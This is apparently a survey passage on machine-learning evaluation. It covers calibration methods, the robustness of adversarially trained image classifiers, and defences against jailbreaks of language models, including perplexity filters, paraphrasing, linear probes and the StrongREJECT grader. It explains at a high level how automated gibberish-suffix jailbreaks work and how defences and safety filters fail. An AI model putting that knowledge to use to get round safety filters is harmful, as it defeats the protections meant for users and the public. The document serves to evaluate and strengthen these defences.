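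## How did deep ensembles and temperature scaling hold up against more elaborate uncertainty methods?

Accuracy doesn't show whether a classifier's confidence is reliable. A doctor who sees a diagnosis made with 90% confidence needs to know whether such diagnoses are right nine times in ten. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned against reading maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the chance that a prediction is right. Researchers have since proposed many ways to make confidence more reliable, often based on Bayesian statistics. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence with one number, and deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, became standard simple baselines for these methods.

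### Calibration error

A classifier is calibrated if its MSP, also called its confidence, matches how often it is right. To measure this, researchers usually sort its predictions into groups by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of predictions × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Here is an example with 100 predictions:

| Predictions in group | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Share × gap |
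|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 84% | 11 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 55% | 65% | 10 | 2.0 |

The calibration error is 10.5%. The gap between the classifier's average confidence (82.5%) and its overall accuracy (76%) is only 6.5 points, because underconfidence in the last group partly offsets overconfidence in the others.

A low calibration error doesn't make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a predictor that always reports how common each class is would be perfectly calibrated. Researchers therefore also use the log loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the right answer), and the Brier score, which is based on the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes. Lower is better for both, and both reward a classifier for telling inputs apart.

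### Dividing by one number

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but less well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, calibration error was 4.85% for an old five-layer network and 16.53% for a 110-layer one. This may be because a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident.

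Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …)

Researchers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image the logits 3 and 0, so its confidence is 95.3%, but it is right on only about 82% of the held-out images with these logits. Dividing the logits by a T of 2 makes them 1.5 and 0 and lowers the confidence to 81.8%, close to the accuracy. The same T lowers the confidence for an image with the logits 1 and 0 from 73.1% to 62.2%. The larger logit stays larger, so the predicted class never changes.

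Guo and colleagues compared temperature scaling with more flexible methods. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling computes each new logit from all the old ones. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed among similar predictions. These are some of the calibration errors:

| Test | Unadjusted | Histogram binning | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling |
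|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 110-layer network | 16.53% | 2.66% | 1.26% | 1.32% | 25.49% |
| ImageNet, 161-layer network | 6.28% | 4.52% | 1.99% | 2.24% | Failed |
| Photographs of 200 bird species | 9.19% | 4.34% | 1.85% | 3.0% | 21.13% |
| Photographs of cars | 4.3% | 1.74% | 2.35% | 2.37% | 10.5% |
| Posts from 20 newsgroups | 8.02% | 3.6% | 4.11% | 4.61% | 9.1% |
| Reuters news articles | 0.85% | 1.75% | 0.91% | 0.66% | 1.58% |

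On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fitted 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images, so it overfitted. Vector scaling learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which made it almost identical to temperature scaling. This similarity is better evidence for temperature scaling than the near tie in scores, because vector scaling could have learned different multipliers.

Guo and colleagues wrote that temperature scaling beat all the other methods on images, but in their results it had the lowest calibration error in only 10 of 15 image tests. It had the lowest error in none of the four text tests, though it never trailed the best method by as much as a percentage point. They also found that newer networks were worse calibrated than older ones, but *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports no general trend for recent or more accurate image models to be worse calibrated.

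### Averaging several networks

Bayesian methods address another source of overconfidence. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on other inputs, and ordinary training picks one. A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to every setting and averages their predictions, weighted by those probabilities. Nobody can do this exactly for a large network, so researchers use approximations. Monte Carlo dropout, for example, switches off random parts of a network while it makes a prediction, repeats this many times and averages the results.

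*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed averaging the predictions of a few ordinary networks. It recommended training five on the same data, each from a different random start and with the examples in a different order. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 25%, the ensemble's probability is 70%, so disagreement lowers its confidence.

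"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" compared ensembles with two approximate Bayesian methods, probabilistic backpropagation and Monte Carlo dropout, on ten datasets where the task was to predict a number, such as a house price, and how uncertain that prediction was. The ensembles had a lower log loss than probabilistic backpropagation on all ten datasets and a lower one than dropout on eight, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. The ensembles' predictions were slightly less accurate than dropout's on eight datasets, so their advantage was in estimating uncertainty.

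This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained each network to predict its own uncertainty, added slightly altered training examples, and copied the competitors' scores from earlier papers. Their ImageNet experiment isolates that effect better, because it varied only the number of networks. One network had an error rate of 22.2% and a log loss of 0.959, five had 19.1% and 0.809, and ten had 18.7% and 0.789. Five networks therefore provided 88% of the improvement in log loss that ten did.

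### When the data change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out data come from the same source as the inputs the classifier will meet later. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They fitted the temperature on ordinary images, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Their ensembles had ten networks. The table gives the quartiles of the calibration error over the 80 distorted versions of each test set:

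| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

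At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did better than the ensemble. At the upper quartile, it removed 38% of the single network's error on CIFAR-10 and 21% on ImageNet, while the ensemble removed 62% and 68%. Strong distortion lowers a network's accuracy more than its confidence, so a temperature fitted on ordinary images is too low for distorted ones.

The results were different for a network that predicted ad clicks. Ovadia and colleagues simulated distribution shift by replacing some of the input categories with random ones. Temperature scaling raised the median calibration error from 9.7% to 11.3%. The ensemble didn't improve calibration either, with a median error of 10.0%, although its Brier score was better than the unadjusted network's. Dropout had the lowest median calibration error, at 8.5%.

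### Many networks from one training run

An ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation to train and run as a single network, whereas fitting a temperature takes less than a second. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) offered a compromise called SWAG. It continues training a network at a high, constant learning rate, so that the parameters move among good settings. SWAG records these settings and fits a normal distribution to them, using their mean and an approximation of their covariance. It then draws new sets of parameters from this distribution and averages the resulting networks' predictions.

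On CIFAR-100, SWAG had a log loss of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for an ensemble of three ordinary networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. The ensemble of five took five times as much computation to train as SWAG, but SWAG took more computation to make predictions because Maddox and colleagues averaged 30 sampled networks for each one. An ensemble of three SWAG models had the lowest log loss of the four, at 0.618.

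Maddox and colleagues noted that the three-network ensemble was accurate but much less calibrated than SWAG. Temperature scaling might have corrected that. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that researchers should compare log losses only after fitting the best temperature for every method. When they did this, ordinary networks matched several Bayesian approximations, including dropout, in most cases on three network designs. Part of the Bayesian methods' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with baselines that lacked temperature scaling.

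Ashukha and colleagues also calculated how many independently trained networks an ensemble would need to match each method. Most popular methods average dozens of predictions but performed only as well as an ensemble of a few networks. These tests used ordinary images, so they don't contradict the results on distorted ones. Maddox and colleagues had likewise found that temperature scaling, combined with averaging a network's parameters, often came close to SWAG on ordinary tests but was ineffective when the test photographs came from a different collection.

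### Would one larger network be enough?

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better because they have more parameters than a single network. They doubled the number of filters in each layer of a single network, and its calibration did not improve under medium or strong distortion.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four small networks with a single larger network chosen to perform as well on ordinary images. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar photographs. The ensemble and the larger network also tended to improve on a small network's predictions for the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary test set and 0.76 on the new one.

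Abe and colleagues then used 137 single networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet to see how performance on ordinary images predicts performance on shifted ones. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, so their gains on shifted images were about what their gains on ordinary images would predict.

This result also weakens the popular explanation that ensembles work because their members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. The members did disagree more about shifted images, but each network was also less confident about them. Abe and colleagues compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally confident, and found nearly the same amount of disagreement.

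Ensembles can still be a sensible choice. Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network, and they acknowledge that training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult. The wider networks that Ovadia and colleagues tested may not have been good enough to match their ensembles. Abe and colleagues refute only the claim that averaging provides a kind of robustness that a better single network can't.

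### Temperature scaling for language models

A base language model, which has only learned to predict text, is often well calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, 2025) had models answer each question many times, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions it answered with 70% confidence, it could lower its training loss by becoming less confident, so ordinary training should remove such miscalibration.

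Developers then usually train models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration was disrupted both by using reinforcement learning for this, which rewards a model for good answers, and by having a model reason step by step before answering.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three kinds of further training on the same small Qwen model and the same data. The average calibration error was 3.4% after training the model to imitate correct answers and 13.5% after reinforcement learning. Training on preferences between pairs of answers had similar effects to reinforcement learning. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning, which also trains models to imitate answers, made them overconfident on a broad test of knowledge. The Qwen model was trained on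 the same kinds of tasks it was tested on, which may explain its better result.

Temperature scaling can correct much of this overconfidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general-purpose language models as content moderators. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and applying them reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models' decisions stayed the same, so they missed as much harmful content and raised as many false alarms as before.

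Temperature scaling is less helpful when a model states its confidence in words. For a model trained with reinforcement learning, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found a best temperature of about 48 on medical exam questions, which squeezed stated confidences of 50% to 100% into 50% to 62%. The ranking of answers by confidence did not change, so the adjustment couldn't help a user decide which ones to reject.

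A temperature fitted on one kind of conversation may also be wrong for another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

### Ensembles of language models

For large language models, the computing resources an ensemble needs are a bigger obstacle. Many researchers therefore use LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original model unchanged. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), an ensemble of three models needs about three times as much memory to train as standard LoRA, while the paper's Bayesian version needs only 0.3% more. But Bayesian versions can also be poorly calibrated on data that differ from their training data. In tests reported in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty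 Estimation* (2026), an earlier method called C-LoRA had a calibration error of 6.5% on the kind of science questions it had trained on, 26.5% on chemistry questions and 30.3% on physics questions.

In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared ensembles of two or three language models with larger single models on the same budget. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss, as Abe and colleagues would have expected, but the gap generally narrowed as the models grew. By the paper's measure, an ensemble's advantage over its average member equals the disagreement among its members. This disagreement shrinks slowly, with 63% to 83% of it remaining when models are ten times as large, depending on the model family. The benefit of enlarging a single model shrinks faster, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will eventually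 outperform single models on the same budget. Ensembles already did so in some tests on specialized data such as chess games and chemical formulas.

This prediction is for models trained separately from the start. Sharing part of the training saves computation but reduces the disagreement that makes an ensemble useful. An ensemble loses about 63% of its disagreement if its members share the first half of their training, and about 82% if they share the first 90%. LoRA ensembles, whose members share an already trained model, disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as ensembles that branched at the same point and retrained all their parameters. Even separately trained models can make the same mistakes, which their disagreement can't reveal.

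## Which claims of robustness survived simple training and adaptive tests?

Ovadia and colleagues distorted their test images without regard to which classifier would be tested on them, whereas an attacker looks for a change that makes a particular classifier fail. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly for that purpose. In the usual test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is often hard to notice. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an ordinary network classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and none of the altered ones.

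Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a program searches for harmful changes within the limit. Robust error is the remaining share. Many researchers have proposed defences meant to raise robust accuracy. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, mentions more than 3,000 papers on the subject and adds that it is often unclear which approaches work.

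### Training on the worst small change

The simplest defence that has lasted is adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues published in 2017. It looks for the network weights θ that solve

minimum over θ of: sum over i of [ maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, as in empirical risk minimization (ERM). The set Δ contains every permitted change δ, such as all changes of at most 8 to each colour value. Suppose a picture of a cat has a loss of 0.1, and the worst permitted change raises it to 2.3. Adversarial training is designed to reduce the 2.3 rather than the 0.1 that ordinary training targets. If Δ contains only δ = 0, the formula becomes ERM.

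Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so a program searches for a bad change to the input in a few steps, typically ten. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this search makes each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

### Stopping early

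By 2020 several newer algorithms had reported better robust accuracy than Madry's method. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that researchers had put the older method at a disadvantage by training it for too long. Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data as training continues, or at least don't get much worse. In adversarial training, robust error on the test images fell sharply just after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then rose for the rest of the run while robust error on the training images kept falling.

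| Dataset | Largest change to a colour value | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

For the ImageNet figures, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that other researchers had released, and its final error varied by about nine points. When they limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each value, the effect was smaller on the first three datasets but larger on ImageNet. With this limit, robust error rose from 28.4% to 31.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.0% to 94.8% on ImageNet. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* later reproduced the pattern on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network.

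The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the network from the best point in training instead of the last. Rice and colleagues' main comparison was with TRADES, a 2019 algorithm that balances errors on ordinary and altered images. TRADES had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which many researchers regarded as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues stopped Madry's method early and got 42.3% with the same network design and test.

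They also ran the TRADES code to the end of training, and its robust error rose from 44.1% at the best point to 50.6%. TRADES had therefore needed early stopping to reach its published result. The earlier comparison had used early stopping for TRADES but not for the older algorithm, much as Melis and colleagues found that researchers had neglected to tune the LSTM.

These figures are flawed because Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose the best point in training. To check how much this mattered, they held out 1,000 training images and used those to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, only 0.2 points higher than when they used the test images.

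Rice and colleagues then tried other remedies for overfitting, tuning each one and training to the end. Masking out part of each image gave a robust error of 48.8%, blending pairs of images gave 49.1%, and two penalties on large weights gave 53.0% and 55.2%. None beat early stopping. The only clear improvement came from adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which lowered robust error to 40.2% when combined with early stopping.

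### Tests designed for the defence

Rice and colleagues accepted the robust error reported for TRADES and questioned only the baseline it was compared with, but for many other defences the reported number itself was wrong.

The inner maximum in the formula explains how this can happen. A test of robustness is a search for a harmful change, and it can fail because no such change exists or because the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on the true value, and a defence that only disrupts the search gets a high score. Researchers guard against this with adaptive evaluation, in which they study how a defence works and design a test for it. Ordinary benchmarks don't need this step because their inputs don't change in response to the classifier.

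In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, leaving out those that came with a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they deprived an attacker's search of the information it needs without removing the classifier's weaknesses. Six of these failed completely, with accuracy falling to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh failed partly, with accuracy falling to 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. One of them, Madry's method, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues found nothing that invalidated its claims.

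Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences that inventors tested adaptively themselves rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading conferences, and all 13 were much less robust than their inventors had reported. The accuracy of most fell to that of a baseline model, so these defences didn't increase robustness at all. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the inventors of all 13, and every group that replied acknowledged the result.

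Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't tell us how often defences fail in general. But they didn't drop any after seeing the results, so the count does show that peer review and an attempt at adaptive testing were not enough to ensure robustness. They also found that adversarial training, the simple baseline, was less robust when combined with many of the defences than when used alone.

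*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gave guidelines for testing defences, because most papers that proposed defences were "quickly shown to be incorrect". Athalye and colleagues had already listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and warned that the list might not cover every case, but many researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that a defence can pass the checklist and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

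### A standard test and a public ranking

An adaptive evaluation can take an expert a long time, and its quality depends on the expert. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack, an automated test meant as a minimum check. It combines four different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The attacks have no settings for the user to choose, so a researcher can't weaken the test by tuning it badly.

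Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 recent papers published at leading conferences. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 classifiers. Some of the researchers had tried to follow the published guidelines.

RobustBench made this kind of check routine by running AutoAttack on every defence it lists. It accepts only defences that behave the same way every time, give the search usable information, and don't run a search of their own before answering. Croce and colleagues explain that defences outside these limits often only make testing harder. They also invite other researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, and the leaderboard ranks each entry by the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for it. These are some of the entries for CIFAR-10 in April 2026:

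| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Adversarial training with 500,000 extra images, 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Adversarial training with early stopping (Rice and colleagues) | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% |

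TRADES and early stopping remained nearly tied under the stronger test. The comparison is not quite fair, because the network that Rice and colleagues submitted was twice as wide as the TRADES network. But their own comparison used the same network design for both.

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a trivial predictor that always answers "cat" is right 10% of the time. Changing the image can't change its answer, so its robust accuracy is also 10%. Five published defences on the leaderboard have a lower robust accuracy than this.

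Most of the later progress came from more data, the one addition that had helped Rice and colleagues. The ten highest entries all train on millions of synthetic images or build on a network that did. The leading classifier, by Bartoldson and colleagues, still uses adversarial training with the TRADES loss, along with 300 million synthetic images, a larger network and an average of the network's weights over training.

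Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale can make networks fully robust. They fitted curves to their results and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their best network. In a small study, they estimated that people also score about 90% on the altered images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looks like its original label. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a network would therefore have to give some answers that people consider wrong.

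Simple adversarial training also remains hard to beat among smaller networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) presents a faster version. It uses held-out images to choose when to stop training and tests with AutoAttack, as its benchmark's rules require. The method reached a robust accuracy of 50.45% on CIFAR-10. In the paper's comparison, only ordinary multi-step adversarial training with weight averaging did better, and it needs several times as much computation.

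Robustness also lowers accuracy on unaltered images, a loss that papers on defences seldom report. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifiers' accuracy averaged 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 12.0 points lower than that of the best ordinary network. The first figure is approximate because about half the matches were with only a similar design.

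The protection from adversarial training may not extend to other kinds of changes to images. In one example from Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network scored 74.4% on 1,000 images covered in heavy simulated fog, while the adversarially trained network from Rice and colleagues scored 22.0%. Averaged over many kinds of distortion, though, adversarial training does help.

### Refuting a claim and shrinking a gain

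In most of the earlier cases, a strong baseline reduced the credit an elaborate method deserved without changing its score. Someone who disagreed could restore the gain by tuning the method better. An adaptive test lowers the score itself. If a defence is supposed to resist all changes up to a certain size, a single method that reliably finds harmful ones refutes the claim, and no later experiment can restore it unless somebody changes the defence. Athalye and colleagues point out that a critic needs only one successful attack, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. The same reasoning applies when somebody recovers knowledge that a language model has supposedly unlearned.

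Breaking a defence refutes only the specific claim made for it, however. Athalye and colleagues kept to the limits that each defence's inventors had set, since an attack that exceeded them would not have tested the original claim. Tramèr and colleagues add that the ideas behind the failed defences might still work in another form. A claim of partial robustness can also weaken without failing entirely. The accuracy of Madry's network under attack has fallen from 47% in the tests by Athalye and colleagues to 44.04% on the leaderboard.

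The two kinds of correction also interact. A defence is often an addition to a network that has already had adversarial training, so the network without the addition is the natural baseline. A standard test may work properly on the baseline and poorly on the version with the addition, which then appears to have helped. MeanSparse, for example, is an add-on from 2024 that reduces small variations in a trained network's activations. Another add-on, from 2021, contains a layer that solves a differential equation. The table shows their robust accuracy on RobustBench, including RobustBench's separate ranking for CIFAR-100:

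| Add-on and dataset | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, after further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (network by Bartoldson and colleagues) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (an earlier network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation layer, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

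Under AutoAttack alone, the add-ons seemed to gain between 1 and 5 points. After further tests, each of the four versions scored below the network it was built on, though two of the deficits are only about half a point, too little to show that MeanSparse did harm. Bunzel, who used the AutoAttack figures, still lists MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier, at 75.28%.

Adversarial training may have held up so well partly because it is easy to test. It changes how a network learns and adds nothing that could confuse the search for adversarial examples, so standard attacks measure its robustness fairly accurately. A complicated defence might be just as robust, but showing this takes much more work.

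### Simple defences for language models

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer such a request anyway. In 2023 researchers showed that a program could generate jailbreaks automatically by adding a string of text, which usually looks like gibberish, to the request. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) adapted standard defences from image classification. Their stated aim was to find out what existing defences could do, not to invent new ones. Like Hendrycks and Gimpel's, theirs was a founding baseline, since there was little earlier work on competing defences to correct.

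The first defence is a perplexity filter. A language model assigns a probability to each word (or part of a word) in the prompt, given the words before it. The filter computes

average surprise = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

and rejects the prompt if the result is above a threshold. Gibberish gets a high value because each piece is hard to predict. A second version of the filter checks short stretches of the prompt separately, so that a strange passage can't hide in a long ordinary text.

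Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. On five models, the filters caught nearly all the machine-generated jailbreaks. But the first version also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the second flagged 8.9%. The second version's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model.

Those rates are too high for a filter that refuses every prompt it flags. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak, the second version would raise almost 90 false alarms for each jailbreak it caught. The filter also detects strange text rather than harmful intent. Its threshold guaranteed that every plainly worded harmful request would pass, so refusing those requests depended on the model's own training.

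The second defence, paraphrasing, has another language model rewrite each prompt before the main model sees it. A good paraphrase keeps the meaning of an ordinary request but is unlikely to reproduce a string of gibberish exactly. Paraphrasing can also lose details and make the answers worse, so Jain and colleagues suggest using it only on prompts that a filter has flagged. A harmless prompt that triggers the filter then still gets an answer, though perhaps a slightly worse one.

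Retokenization is a milder change. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the same text can usually be divided in several ways. Retokenization uses an unusual division, such as splitting a common word into several pieces. The wording stays the same, but a machine-generated string may stop working if it depends on an exact sequence of tokens. This change, too, is likely to make the model's answers worse, because the model was trained on much less text divided that way.

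Jain and colleagues also tested the perplexity filter adaptively, and it held up better than similar defences had for images. They attribute this to the difficulty of searching for attacks in text, where existing programs needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as those for images. A defence that further increases the computation needed can be useful even if it isn't perfect. The result depends on the search programs available in 2023, and Jain and colleagues left open whether better ones would overturn it. Adversarial training, the most durable defence for images, did not transfer easily to language models in their experiments.

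### What counts as a successful jailbreak?

Weak evaluation has exaggerated the success of jailbreak attacks, as well as that of defences for image classifiers. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, note that many papers claimed jailbreak success rates near 100%. They compared existing automatic graders with human judgments and found that the graders substantially overstated how well jailbreaks worked.

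The usual problem is that a model can fail to refuse without giving useful help. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that overcome a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable, so its answers may be vague or wrong. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests, refuses 20, and gives useless answers to 70 and useful answers to 10. The jailbreak's success rate is 80% if the grader counts every answer that isn't a refusal, but 10% if it counts only useful answers.

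Inflated success rates can also make a defence look better than it is. If a defence turned the 70 useless answers into refusals, measured jailbreak success would fall from 80% to 10% with the first grader but stay at 10% with the second, because the model would still give the same 10 useful answers.

The StrongREJECT grader is fairly simple. Under the instructions reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a language model judges whether an answer is an explicit refusal, then rates how convincing and how specific it is, each from 1 to 5. If the two ratings are rescaled to 0–1 and averaged, an answer rated 2 for convincingness and 1 for specificity scores 0.125, while a grader that checks only for refusals would count it as a full success. The model is told to choose the higher rating when in doubt, so strict grading is unlikely to explain many jailbreaks' low scores.

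*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared several graders and found that the choice of grader can change a study's conclusions. StrongREJECT and the newer JADES did best. JADES divides a harmful request into smaller criteria and scores each one, and StrongREJECT also avoids asking a model for a single overall verdict. A classifier trained for the task on human labels was also competitive. The comparison covers only two datasets, and the paper recommends checking a grader against several kinds of jailbreak before relying on it.

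### Probes as cheap filters

Developers can also screen conversations with a separate classifier, often another language model trained to recognize harmful requests. Running a second model on every conversation takes a lot of compute. A probe takes much less because it uses activations the main model has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, compares a weighted sum of these activations with a threshold, much as linear discriminant analysis does with an example's measurements.

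*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models outperformed language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Much of the paper is about improving the probes' design and training, so these were not the simplest probes. They also learned from labelled examples, while the language models worked from a prompt, so the advantage could come partly from the extra information. Regina Barzilay pointed out the same kind of weakness to Daumé in 2005.

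*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) made a harder comparison by testing a linear probe against classifiers trained for the task. One classifier was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and another came from a model about a third as large. The probe stopped more jailbreaks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the Haiku one. It reached this level with a quarter of the training data, and more examples didn't improve it.

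The two filters were nearly tied at catching jailbreaks, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Most people who ask about chemistry or biology have no harmful purpose, and a filter that often refuses them would be hard to use. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) suggests that probes raise these false alarms because they can detect that a request is risky but can't judge whether its context makes it acceptable.

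The best system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the probe to check every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final decision depends on the average of their two scores. On exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, this combination could stop more jailbreaks than the Haiku classifier alone while using about a hundredth of the computation. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to a second check. Jain and colleagues similarly proposed paraphrasing a flagged prompt instead of rejecting it.

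## Can a prompt or a keyword filter pass tests of unlearning?

A filter can stop a language model from passing on dangerous knowledge without removing that knowledge from the model. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers may want this because someone has a legal right to have personal data removed, because the model can reproduce copyrighted books, or because it contains information that would help people build weapons or break into computer networks.

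Ideally, the result would match a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Retraining a large model for every request would cost too much, so researchers usually approximate the result by fine-tuning, which means training the existing model a little further. They collect a forget set of texts to remove and a retain set of texts to preserve, then minimize

forget loss + λ × retain loss

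The retain loss is low when the model predicts the retain set well. In the simplest version, called gradient ascent, the forget loss is low when the model predicts the forget set badly. Nothing limits how bad those predictions can get, so gradient ascent can ruin the whole model.

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) used three benchmarks to compare fine-tuning with simpler methods that leave the model unchanged. They either put an instruction before each question or filtered the questions or answers.

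### Harry Potter, invented authors and weapons

The first benchmark, "Who's Harry Potter?", has 300 questions about the books. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books. Thaker and colleagues told the models to answer as if they had never known the series. This halved the familiarity score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but 20 steps of fine-tuning worked better. GPT-4 with the same prompt scored lower than any of the fine-tuned Llama models, but the models differ so much that this is weak evidence about the methods.

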